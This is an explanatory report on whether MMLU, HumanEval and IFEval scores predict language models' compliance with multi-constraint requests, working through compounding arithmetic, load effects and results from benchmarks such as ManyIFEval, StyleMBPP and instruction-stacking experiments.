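# Do MMLU, HumanEval and IFEval scores predict how language models handle compound instructions?

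## What the three benchmarks measure and what a compound instruction asks

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Researchers and companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. Developers usually publish one summary number per benchmark, the headline score, and buyers use it as a guide to how the model will do on their own work. MMLU has long served this purpose for knowledge, HumanEval for programming and IFEval for following instructions.

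Most tasks in these benchmarks are short and have a single requirement, while requests at work often have several. Someone who wants a customer email may specify its length, its tone, the words to avoid and the facts it must get right, and will send the email back if it misses any of these. A compound instruction is a request like this, with several requirements, or constraints, that one response must meet together. Whether the three scores predict how a model handles such requests depends first on what each score measures.

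### MMLU

The test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) is meant to measure the knowledge a model picks up from its training text. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, using free sources that included practice papers for medical licensing exams. The test set holds 14,079 of these questions. In one high-school mathematics question, the model must choose whether the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains 75, 76, 22 or 23 numbers (the answer is 76).

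The scoring procedure matters more here than the questions. The researchers show the model up to five solved examples, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and count the most likely letter as its choice. The model doesn't write a reply, so it cannot ramble or ignore the required format. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this procedure because they considered free text notoriously hard to evaluate.

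Testers can also run MMLU on written replies. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did so with commercial chatbots in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They used pattern matching, with a second model as backup, to extract the chosen answers. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it barely penalizes a model for burying its answer in three paragraphs.

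### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The researchers wrote them by hand because the public code used to train their models already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the rest. For example, `incr_list` can be solved with one line of code that adds 1 to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. A program then runs the answer against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, each checking that a given input produces the right output.

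The score is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the researchers draw n samples for a problem (they used 200), count the c samples that pass, and average over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k samples that contain no passing one. Suppose that 20 of 200 samples pass. The problem then contributes 0.10 to pass@1 and about 0.66 to pass@10. Codex, the model that the paper introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. For a user who gets one reply and has no unit tests to hand, pass@1 is the relevant figure. (The k here counts attempts. Below, k is the number of constraints in a request.)

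HumanEval mostly does not test compound instructions. An answer has to pass every unit test, but the tests for a problem all check the same behaviour, not whether the code has comments, avoids a certain library or stays under thirty lines. A few problems do combine conditions. One requires the sum of the odd elements in even positions, and Codex solved it in a single attempt with probability 0.17, compared with 0.9 for the simpler `incr_list`. Two problems are weak evidence, but Chen and colleagues also listed descriptions of long chains of operations among Codex's weaknesses.

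### IFEval

Of the three benchmarks, only IFEval was built to measure compliance with instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) observed that people disagree about whether a text has a funny tone, so they used only verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. They defined 25 types, including a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, a ban on commas, and output entirely in JSON, a standard data format.

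IFEval has 541 prompts. To make them, its developers added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt themselves. According to *M-IFEval* (2025), which extends the benchmark to other languages, 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. The average is 1.54 constraints per prompt.

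One item is the question "Who built the first artificial ice rink?", followed by a request for the name, location and year in less than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a reply within the limit passes even if it names the wrong builder or leaves out the year.

Zhou and colleagues score each reply in two ways. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply as written. This fails some replies unfairly. For example, a model told to end an email with an exact sentence may put that sentence in bold, and the formatting marks then prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the reply, made by removing the formatting asterisks, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. If any version passes, the constraint counts as met. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can pass replies that should fail,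 since a reply that is too long may meet a word limit once its first line is removed.

They also count in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual constraints that the model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which it meets all of them. The two scorings and two counts give four numbers for each of the two models in the paper, as follows.

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
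|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07 | 46.95 | 55.76 | 59.11 |

A reported IFEval score may be any of the benchmark's four accuracy scores or their mean. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the mean and describes this as the standard protocol. The highest and lowest of the four scores differ by more than 8 points for GPT-4 and by 16 for the weaker PaLM 2 S.

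The difference between the two counts comes up throughout the evidence on compound instructions, so this report gives them names that do not depend on IFEval. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that a model satisfies. The joint pass rate is the share of requests on which it satisfies every constraint. If a model misses exactly one constraint in each of ten requests with eight constraints each, its constraint-level pass rate is 87.5% and its joint pass rate is zero. A study's label for its metric does not always show which rate it reports. For example, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines "prompt-level" accuracy as the average share of constraints met, which is a constraint-level rate.

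The two rates cannot differ very much on IFEval because they are identical for the 305 prompts with a single constraint. Even the prompt-level score therefore mostly measures how well a model follows one constraint at a time.

### Current scores and saturation

MMLU scores rose quickly until there was little room left to improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 43.9 for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8 for OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. Developers have since begun to omit the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both 2026 models, come with no MMLU score. Developers have begun to omit HumanEval too. The table of developers' coding scores in *Beyond Passing Tests*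 (2026) has only results on newer tests for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

IFEval is still in use, but the top scores are close together. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. In autumn 2026, the best result on the score tracker LLM Reference was 96.8, with no record of who ran the test. LFM3-1.7B scored 96.66 by its developer's own measurement, with 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3. These figures may not all be the same one of IFEval's four accuracies, and it would be rash to conclude from them that a model this small follows instructions as well as GPT-5 does, particularly because researchers, including Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, now use checkers of this kind as the reward in training.

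A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index $e^{-R^2}$, where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. It is 0.92 for MATH-500, a mathematics test whose top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2.

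They examined 60 benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and IFEval, and classed the 29 that scored 0.7 or more on their index as highly saturated. That count depends on their formula for the standard error, which uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself and so makes the error much larger. When they switched to the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same band.

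Small gaps between high scores can come from sampling error alone. If the test items are a random sample and the two models' results are independent, two models near 95% on IFEval have to differ by about 2.6 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 95% confidence level. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, they have to differ by about 4.7 points. MMLU is so large that 0.7 points is enough for two models near 90%, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the sensitivity of MMLU scores to changes in the prompt at 4% to 5%. The same report says that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question. A near-tie on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike even in the ability it measures, let alone in another one.

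Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a saturated test is valid, the models clustered at the top may simply have mastered the task. Models that score 96% on IFEval are good at short requests with one or two checkable constraints.

### A request with eight constraints

Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One compiled 21 constraints of the kind found in business writing. The following request draws on their list.

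> Write a marketing email for an online savings account. The account pays 4.5% a year, has no monthly fee and carries deposit insurance up to $250,000. Use two or three paragraphs, and keep every sentence to 25 words or fewer. Address the reader as {{FirstName}}. Use the words "simplify" and "opportunity", and do not use "risk" or "problem". Keep the tone warm throughout. Give a reason for every benefit you claim, and get every figure right.

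Here k is 8. A program can check some of the constraints, but others need a person or an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the reply meets the requirement.

| Constraint | Checker | MMLU | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three paragraphs | Program | No | No | Nearly: an exact number of paragraphs |
| No sentence over 25 words | Program | No | No | No: it counts words and sentences per reply only |
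| {{FirstName}} as form of address | Program | No | No | Nearly: placeholders in square brackets |
| Two required words | Program | No | No | Yes |
| Two forbidden words | Program | No | No | Yes |
| One warm tone | Judge | No | No | No |
| A reason for every benefit | Judge | No | No | No |
| Correct figures | Judge | No: it tests facts learned in training | No | No |

IFEval covers two of the eight directly and two more approximately, and it never sets more than three constraints at once. MMLU and HumanEval cover none. They measure whether the core of the answer is right, which Purpura and colleagues call task accuracy and distinguish from compliance with rules about how the answer should look. A model can achieve either without the other. The bank's customer needs both in the same email, but none of the three benchmarks scores both on the same reply.

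Two other kinds of request are easily confused with this one. The first is a prompt that contains several tasks, such as translating a letter, summarising it and drafting a reply. The model can do these one after another in separate passages, whereas the savings-account constraints all apply to the same few sentences, and giving a reason for every benefit makes it harder to keep those sentences short. The second is a conversation in which the user adds constraints over time, such as asking for formal language at the start and a limit of a hundred words five messages later. The model then has to follow the new constraint while still following the old one. Results on one kind of request may not carry over to another.

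### What a score could predict

Saying that benchmark scores predict performance on compound requests can mean two things. It can mean that a model's score indicates how well it will do, such as what joint pass rate a user should expect at eight constraints from a model that scores 95% on IFEval. Testing this requires measuring joint pass rates on compound requests and comparing them with what the benchmark score implied. It can also mean that the model with the higher benchmark score is the better one on compound requests. Testing that claim requires running many models on both the benchmark and compound requests, then computing a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two tests order the same models.

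Either claim can hold without the other. For example, three models with IFEval scores of 95, 90 and 85 might complete 60%, 50% and 40% of eight-constraint requests. The scores would rank the models correctly, but anyone who expected the top model to complete 95% of the requests would be badly disappointed. A score might also predict neither order nor level. Whether it predicts order depends heavily on which models a study includes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter while failing to order closely matched models. A high correlation across forty models of every size could therefore disappear among the five that a buyer is choosing between.

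Psychologists who design tests for people have terms for what is at stake. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on something outside the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Predictive validity can suffer even when the questions stay the same. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to chatbots' public interfaces and to the programming interfaces on which testers normally run benchmarks, and the public versions averaged 3.4 points lower in accuracy. (Providers do not disclose exactly which model answers in each case, so part of that gap may come from different models.)

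Poor prediction of compliance would not count against MMLU as a test of knowledge or HumanEval as a test of programming, because their makers never offered them for this purpose. Poor prediction by IFEval would cast doubt on its construct validity, because Zhou and colleagues presented it as a measure of the ability to follow instructions. Purpura and colleagues already object that some of its constraints, such as a set number of words in capitals, have little to do with real applications, and Zhou and colleagues themselves named more realistic prompts as future work. Dong and colleagues defend the benchmark more narrowly, arguing that a model that cannot reliably handle constraints this simple will not handle harder ones. If they are right, a low IFEval score is a good reason to expect trouble with the savings-account email, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model will handle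 it well.

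## What single-instruction scores imply by arithmetic

Multiplication turns a single-constraint score into a forecast for compound requests, provided that a model's failures are independent. Suppose that a model meets any one constraint with probability p, and that meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet the next. It then meets two constraints with probability p × p, and all k of them with probability

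$$P_{\text{joint}} = p^k$$

If some constraints are harder than others, the predicted joint pass rate is the product of their separate pass rates. The joint rate falls as constraints are added, even if the model handles the twentieth as well as the first.

Take two models that meet 97% and 98% of single constraints. The product rule gives these joint pass rates:

| Constraints in the request (k) | 97% model | 98% model |
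|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 94% |
| 8 | 78% | 85% |
| 20 | 54% | 67% |
| 40 | 30% | 45% |

A one-point difference in single-instruction scores, which few buyers would notice, becomes a gap of about 12 points at twenty constraints. The gap peaks at 15 points near forty constraints and then shrinks because both success rates approach zero.

IFEval cannot reliably detect the one-point difference. The benchmark contains 834 constraints, so the two models would meet about 809 and 817 of them. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

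$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{834} + \frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{834}} \approx 0.0076$$

To be significant at the usual 95% level, the gap between two models' scores has to reach 1.96 times its standard error, or 1.5 points. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 1,900 constraints. These figures treat the two sets of results as independent, but both models answer the same prompts, so a paired comparison might detect somewhat smaller gaps. The uncertainty also compounds across constraints. A score of 97% on 834 constraints is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 95.8% to 98.2%, which under the product rule means a 43% to 69% chance of satisfying twenty constraints at once.

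Zhou and colleagues' IFEval results provide a first check of the rule. Applying GPT-4's strict rate for individual constraints, 83.57%, to the benchmark's mix of prompts with one, two and three constraints gives a forecast prompt-level score of 76.4%, and the measured score was 76.89%. For PaLM 2 S, the forecast is 43.5% and the measured score 43.07%. Both forecasts are within about half a percentage point of the measured score, but a good fit at up to three constraints is weak evidence about twenty. Only the constraint-level rate can be used as p, because the prompt-level score already includes some compounding.

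### When failures are not independent

The 97% model fails each of twenty constraints on 3% of requests. How many requests this spoils depends on where the failures fall. If no two ever fall on the same request, they spoil 20 × 3% = 60% of requests and the joint pass rate is 40%. If they all fall on the same requests, they spoil only 3% and the joint pass rate is 97%. In general,

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - k(1-p)\bigr) \le P_{\text{joint}} \le p$$

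*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) derives the same bounds for the chance that a model correctly recalls all of several facts in its prompt. Its version allows the facts to have different recall rates, and the upper bound is then the lowest of those rates.

For the 98% model, the bounds at twenty constraints are 60% and 98%. Nearly all of this range falls within the 97% model's range, so the model with the lower single-constraint score could have the higher joint pass rate. At 34 or more constraints, the lower bound for the 97% model is zero.

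The bounds are more useful for working back from a target success rate. If a user needs a model to meet all twenty constraints in 90% of requests, dividing the tolerated 10% failure rate by twenty gives 0.5% per constraint. A model that meets each constraint in at least 99.5% of such requests is therefore certain to reach the target, however the failures are related.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how strongly failures on different constraints are correlated. Vasileva gave 15 models requests with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. For each pair of constraints, she computed the φ coefficient, a correlation between two pass-or-fail outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The average across 601 pairs was only 0.067. The highest values were for pairs that depend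 on the same feature of the reply. For example, φ was 0.50 between asking for an exact number of sentences and asking for sentences whose first letters spell a given word, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

Sometimes a single fault makes a reply fail several constraints at once. Vasileva told models to put their answers inside marked tags, but about 27% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies had no usable tags. For those replies, the scoring program graded the model's reasoning text along with its answer, and constraints tended to fail together. This is partly a fault of the test, but a refusal or a reply cut off halfway would have a similar effect in ordinary use.

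The independence found in text does not hold for images. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also asked models to select objects from pictured scenes under several constraints, and φ averaged 0.89. A model that misperceives the scene gets nearly everything about it wrong. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for text requests with checkable constraints, but the evidence for it comes from testing those constraints, and it may not hold for others, such as tone and factual accuracy in the savings-account email.

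### Averages over unequal models and prompts

When requests vary in difficulty, raising a benchmark average to the power k underestimates how often a model meets all k constraints, even if the constraints within each request are independent. Suppose that half of all requests are easy, and a model meets each of their constraints 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and the rate is 50%. The average rate is 70%, so the estimate for requests with eight constraints is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. But the model completes 43% of the easy requests and 0.4% of the hard ones, which is about 22% overall. Averaging over two models with rates of 90% and 50% causes the same error.

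This happens because the curve of p^k bends upward, so gains above the average outweigh losses below it (Jensen's inequality). The same effect can also raise the 97% model's joint pass rate. If its average combines 99% on nine requests in ten with 79% on the rest, the joint pass rate at twenty constraints is 74% instead of 54%.

Differences in pass rate between constraints within a request instead make the joint pass rate lower than the average implies. If every request has eight constraints, four that the model meets 90% of the time and four that it meets 50% of the time, the joint pass rate is 4%, slightly below the 6% implied by the 70% average. Raising the average to the power of the number of constraints can therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high, depending on whether pass rates vary mainly between requests or within them.

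Vasileva's results show a large averaging effect of this kind. At eight constraints, the 15 models together met 40.7% of individual constraints and completed 5.7% of requests. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power predicts a completion rate of 0.08%, about one-seventieth of the actual rate. Much of the gap comes from pooling models that performed very differently. At that load, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging predicts about 1.5%. Differences between requests and correlated failures must account for the rest.

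Vasileva reports that joint success exceeded a forecast that assumed independence at nearly every load, but the size of the excess is hard to interpret. At k = 1, the excess was 26 points, when it should have been zero because there is only one instruction. The forecast evidently used pass rates averaged over all loads, which are too low for short requests.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three checkable constraints. With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was 41% or 16%. By the product rule, a model at 41% would have kept 17% of its single-constraint rate, and a model at 16% less than 3%.

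Xu and colleagues' selection of tasks may explain part of the difference. They kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which probably removed more of the awkward combinations at three constraints than at one. Still, the error is in the direction expected from the averaging effect, and the relative error is largest for weak models.

### Compounding and load

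So far we have assumed that p stays the same however long the request is. In practice, a model may also get worse at each constraint as others are added. This decline, called load, is easy to confuse with compounding because both lower the joint pass rate. Compounding follows from arithmetic alone and affects every model with a constraint-level rate below 100%. Load lowers the constraint-level rate itself, at a speed that varies by model.

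A simple formula shows how much load can matter. Let p be the rate for a single constraint, and let each further constraint multiply the rate by a factor r. With k constraints the rate is p × r^(k−1), and if failures are otherwise independent,

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p^k \, r^{k(k-1)}$$

At twenty constraints the exponent of r is 380, so even small losses greatly reduce the joint pass rate. If the 98% model loses 0.2% of its rate with each added constraint, its joint pass rate drops from 67% to 31%, below the 54% of a 97% model that loses nothing. If the 97% model lost 1% per added constraint, its joint pass rate would be about 1%.

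A single-constraint test cannot measure r because it never varies the load. Vasileva fitted a similar factor for each model, using constraints that were often much harder than IFEval's, and obtained values from 0.721 to 0.977. For recall, Ravulapalli and Chadha infer from fitted curves that if two models' performance falls at different rates as the load grows, the model that does better under a lenient standard can do worse under a strict one. They do not report observing such a reversal.

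Even independent requirements are harder to meet together than separately, so a low joint pass rate alone does not show that combining requirements makes each one harder to meet. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models play a described user, found that GPT-6 Sol led GPT-6 Luna by 23.9 points in the share of tasks with every requirement met, but by only 16.9 points in average credit. The paper cautions that, for the same reason, neither figure establishes that combining requirements adds difficulty. Testing for that effect requires matched versions of the same task, with one requirement and with several.

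### ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks built on this plan. ManyIFEval takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gives each one in ten versions, with one to ten constraints, for 2,160 prompts in all. It uses 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, leaving out those that combine badly or that models rarely meet even alone, and includes only compatible combinations. StyleMBPP takes 500 short Python problems and adds one to six style rules to each, such as lines of at most 79 characters, variable names of at least three characters and a licence notice in the file. Programs check every constraint in both benchmarks.

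Of the ten models Harada and colleagues tested, the four below perform similarly on single constraints but diverge as constraints are added. The third column applies the product rule to each model's success rate on a single constraint, and the fifth applies it to the constraint-level rate when there are ten constraints.

| Model | One constraint alone | Forecast for ten | Constraint-level rate at ten | Forecast from that rate | Measured joint rate at ten |
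|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 60% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Three models each met a single constraint 95% of the time but completed 48%, 38% and 2% of requests with ten constraints. The 95% figures come from 216 prompts and are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is too little to explain this spread. If a model still met each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently, it would complete about 60% of the requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this compounding accounts for most of the loss. For Qwen2.5-72B, nearly all of the gap between the 60% forecast and the 2% result comes from load, meaning that the model meets each constraint less often when there are ten. Multiplying the per-constraint success rates measured at ten constraints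 predicts the completion rate within 5 points for all four models, so dependence between failures matters much less here than load.

Harada and colleagues also set their results beside published scores for three models. HumanEval-Mul is a multilingual variant of HumanEval.

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval-Mul | IFEval | ManyIFEval, k = 10 | StyleMBPP, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 19% | 1% |
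| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.3 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 2% | 11% |

DeepSeek-V3 leads on all three standard benchmarks but comes last on StyleMBPP. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are 0.2 points apart on IFEval and 19 points apart on ManyIFEval. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and Harada and colleagues chose these three because their standard scores were close. The results do show that models with similar standard scores can differ in how well they follow compound instructions.

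On StyleMBPP, the line-length limit accounts for many of the failures on six-rule requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when all six applied. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. The licence notice adds long lines of prose to the file, which may be the cause, though Harada and colleagues do not test this. Since the joint pass rate cannot exceed the lowest individual rate, these models could complete at most 2% and 20% of the six-rule requests, and they completed 1% and 13%. Claude's average constraint-level rate was still 80%. The sixth power of that is 26%, far above the actual 1%, because the average obscures the near-total failure on one rule.

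### How well the forecasts work

Testing every combination of constraints would be far too expensive, so Harada and colleagues looked for ways to predict the joint pass rate. They compared five predictors on six of their models. The product rule appears twice, once with each constraint's pass rate when it is the only one, and once with its pass rate in requests of the length being forecast. The beta-binomial model gives requests different success probabilities, drawn from a common distribution, and so allows for the averaging effect. Logistic regression on the number of constraints fits the curve

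$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{joint}}}{1-P_{\text{joint}}} = a + bk$$

in which every added constraint multiplies the odds of complete success by the same factor. A last version also includes which constraints the request contains. The table gives the average absolute error of each predictor in percentage points.

| Predictor | ManyIFEval, k = 5 | ManyIFEval, k = 10 | StyleMBPP, k = 3 | StyleMBPP, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
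| Product of rates for lone constraints | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Product of rates at the same k | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic, number of constraints | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic, number and identity | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Of the five, only the product rule with lone-constraint rates can be computed from single-constraint scores alone, and it misses by 34 points at ten constraints. Its forecasts correlate with the results at 0.90 on ManyIFEval and 0.73 on StyleMBPP, though this may be partly because both decline as constraints accumulate. The product rule is excellent when the rates are measured at the same k, but measuring them requires running the long requests, which give the joint pass rate directly.

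Logistic regression on the number of constraints is the practical choice. Harada and colleagues summarise its error as about 10%, meaning that its average errors are within 10 percentage points, and most are well below that. Because these errors are differences in pass rates, they make forecasts for weak models look more accurate than they are. Three of the six models completed 4% or less of the ten-constraint requests, so any forecast close to zero for them will have a small error.

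The regression was also tested on the same constraint types it was trained on. The training and test prompts shared no writing or coding tasks, no combinations of five constraints on ManyIFEval, and no combinations of three on StyleMBPP. StyleMBPP has six style rules, so only one combination is possible at k = 6, and that result does not test new combinations.

Forecasts were less reliable for requests longer than any in the training data. After training on ManyIFEval requests with up to nine constraints, the regression missed the ten-constraint rate by 3 points on average. The error rose to 9 points when the training requests had at most seven constraints, and to 15 when they had at most five, not much less than the average rate of 19%. On StyleMBPP, after training on requests with up to three rules, the error at six rules was 14 points, and the forecasts barely tracked the differences between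 models (a correlation of 0.28).

Vasileva's forecast extrapolated further but had an easier target. A curve fitted to requests with one to eight constraints predicted the constraint-level rate at nine to twelve within 0.2 points, averaged over all 15 models. Forecasts for individual models, which are what a buyer needs, were less accurate. Ten of the 15 models did better at twelve constraints than their own curves predicted.

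### What a small test can forecast

Harada and colleagues found that estimates for GPT-4o stabilised with about 500 prompts on ManyIFEval and 300 on StyleMBPP, which in both cases is 50 tasks at each number of constraints. They did not repeat this analysis for the other models, so 50 is only a sensible starting point.

A user with one kind of request needs less testing, because they don't need a curve. To estimate how often a model will get the eight-constraint savings-account email right, they can request a hundred such emails, with different accounts and figures, and count the ones that meet every constraint. If the joint pass rate is near 50%, a hundred requests give an estimate within about 10 points either way. This is crude, but it includes any effect of load. The product rule turns a single-constraint score of 97% into a joint rate of 78% without allowing for load, and even if load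 has no effect, the joint rate could be anywhere from 76% to 97%.

Using many constraints per request also distinguishes close models with fewer replies. If the true joint pass rates of the 97% and 98% models at twenty constraints are 54% and 67%, about 120 requests to each model are enough for the difference to reach significance, compared with about 1,900 if each request has one constraint. The total number of constraints checked is similar.

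The checking method can invalidate such a test. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge on ManyIFEval, it put the joint pass rate at 82% for five constraints and 66% for ten, while the checking programs found 57% and 21%. The judge missed more failures as the number of constraints grew, which hid most of the decline. Tests should therefore use programs to check every constraint that a program can check.

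It also helps to record the result for each constraint separately. A user who logs only complete successes would see Claude 3.5 Sonnet fail almost every six-rule program without knowing that one rule was responsible. The types of constraints in a request can matter as much as their number. Purpura and colleagues found that compliance fluctuated at 7 to 15 constraints, apparently depending on which constraints were included and how they interacted.

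A user also can't safely apply a curve from one kind of task to another. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested three models on three types of task with up to twenty instructions at a time, and the models' ranking changed with the task. By testing a few hundred of their own prompts, users can forecast results for similar requests with up to the largest number of constraints tested, and perhaps one more.

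## Experiments that stack more constraints on one request

Harada and colleagues used at most ten constraints, which they had chosen to be compatible. Two experiments from 2026 go up to twelve and twenty on newer models. In both, compliance falls steeply. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the drop to conflicts between particular constraints, while Vasileva attributes it to the number of constraints.

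### Stacks of up to twenty constraints

For *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Atul Anand and Sourav Chattaraj wrote 24 short constraints on format, length, word choice, structure, reasoning and content. They set aside two that need an LLM judge and used the 22 that a program can check, including valid JSON, at most 50 words, at least 150 words, exactly five bullet points, no capital letters, a section headed "Assumptions" and a mention of a year. They drew 30 random sets, or stacks, of each size (1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 20 constraints) and attached each stack to ten requests for advice, which gave about 300 replies per model at each size.

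The table gives constraint-level pass rates. The last two columns are for school mathematics problems and HumanEval problems, which replaced the requests for advice.

| Model | 1 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 20, mathematics | 20, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 59.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 44.3% |

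The three models score within a point of each other when a request has one constraint. With five constraints, they are about two points apart, and GPT-5-mini is nominally ahead. With twenty, GPT-5-mini meets a third as many constraints as Sonnet. A test like IFEval, which has at most three constraints per prompt, would probably not have shown this gap.

The ranking changes on code, where GPT-5-mini matches Sonnet and scores ten points higher than Gemini. Its collapse on advice and mathematics therefore doesn't extend to every kind of task, and the advice results would be a poor basis for choosing between these models for programming.

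### Impossible stacks

Some of these stacks were impossible to satisfy. In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight constraints and met four. Its reply was valid JSON, mentioned a year, stayed under 50 words and used the word "therefore". It failed the other four, which required a closing line beginning "Summary:", a section headed "Assumptions", a first line of at most ten words, and no capital letters.

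The choice of JSON made only two of the four failures unavoidable, though Anand and Chattaraj attribute all four to it. A JSON reply has no place for the summary line or the heading. But it can open with a bracket on its own line, which keeps the first line very short, and JSON doesn't require capitals. The best possible reply to this request meets six of the eight constraints.

By their count, 15 of the 231 possible pairs are logically impossible, and nine of those involve JSON. They deliberately left such pairs in, because nobody screens real prompts for feasibility. This makes their curve hard to interpret, since the number of impossible pairs grows with the stack. A random stack of five contains 0.65 of them on average, and a stack of twenty contains about 12. Going by their list of pairs, the best possible reply to a stack of twenty meets 16 to 18 of the constraints, depending on which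 two of the 22 are missing. That is about 82% on average, so some of the drop from 96% is unavoidable.

The choice of which constraints to sacrifice also affects the gaps between models, because some choices rule out more constraints than others. With all 22 constraints in force, a reply can meet 18 if it drops JSON, lower case, the code fence (a marker around the whole reply) and one of the two length limits, but at most 12 if it uses JSON. That choice alone can change a score by up to 27 percentage points, more than the 17 points between Sonnet and Gemini at size twenty. It cannot fully explain GPT-5-mini's 20%, which is far below what even a JSON reply could score.

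Models may well make similar sacrifices. Vasileva's benchmark included 444 deliberately impossible requests, and when a required word contained a forbidden letter, all 15 models usually included the word despite the ban. But a contradiction over one letter is much simpler than balancing JSON against nine other constraints. Counting how often each model kept JSON in the large stacks would show whether models make similar sacrifices there.

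### Tests of every pair

To find out which constraints clash, Anand and Chattaraj also ran all 231 pairs as two-constraint requests. For constraints A and B they calculated

$$\text{interaction} = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

where the first term is the share of replies that met both, and P(A) and P(B) are the pass rates of each constraint alone. A negative value means that the pair is harder than its parts suggest. Sonnet always produced exactly five bullet points when asked for nothing else, and always produced an "Assumptions" section with at least two items. Asked for both, it failed every time, although three bullets of advice and two of assumptions would have done. Other pairs helped each other. Asking for named sources, for example, went well with constraints that gave the sources a section to appear in.

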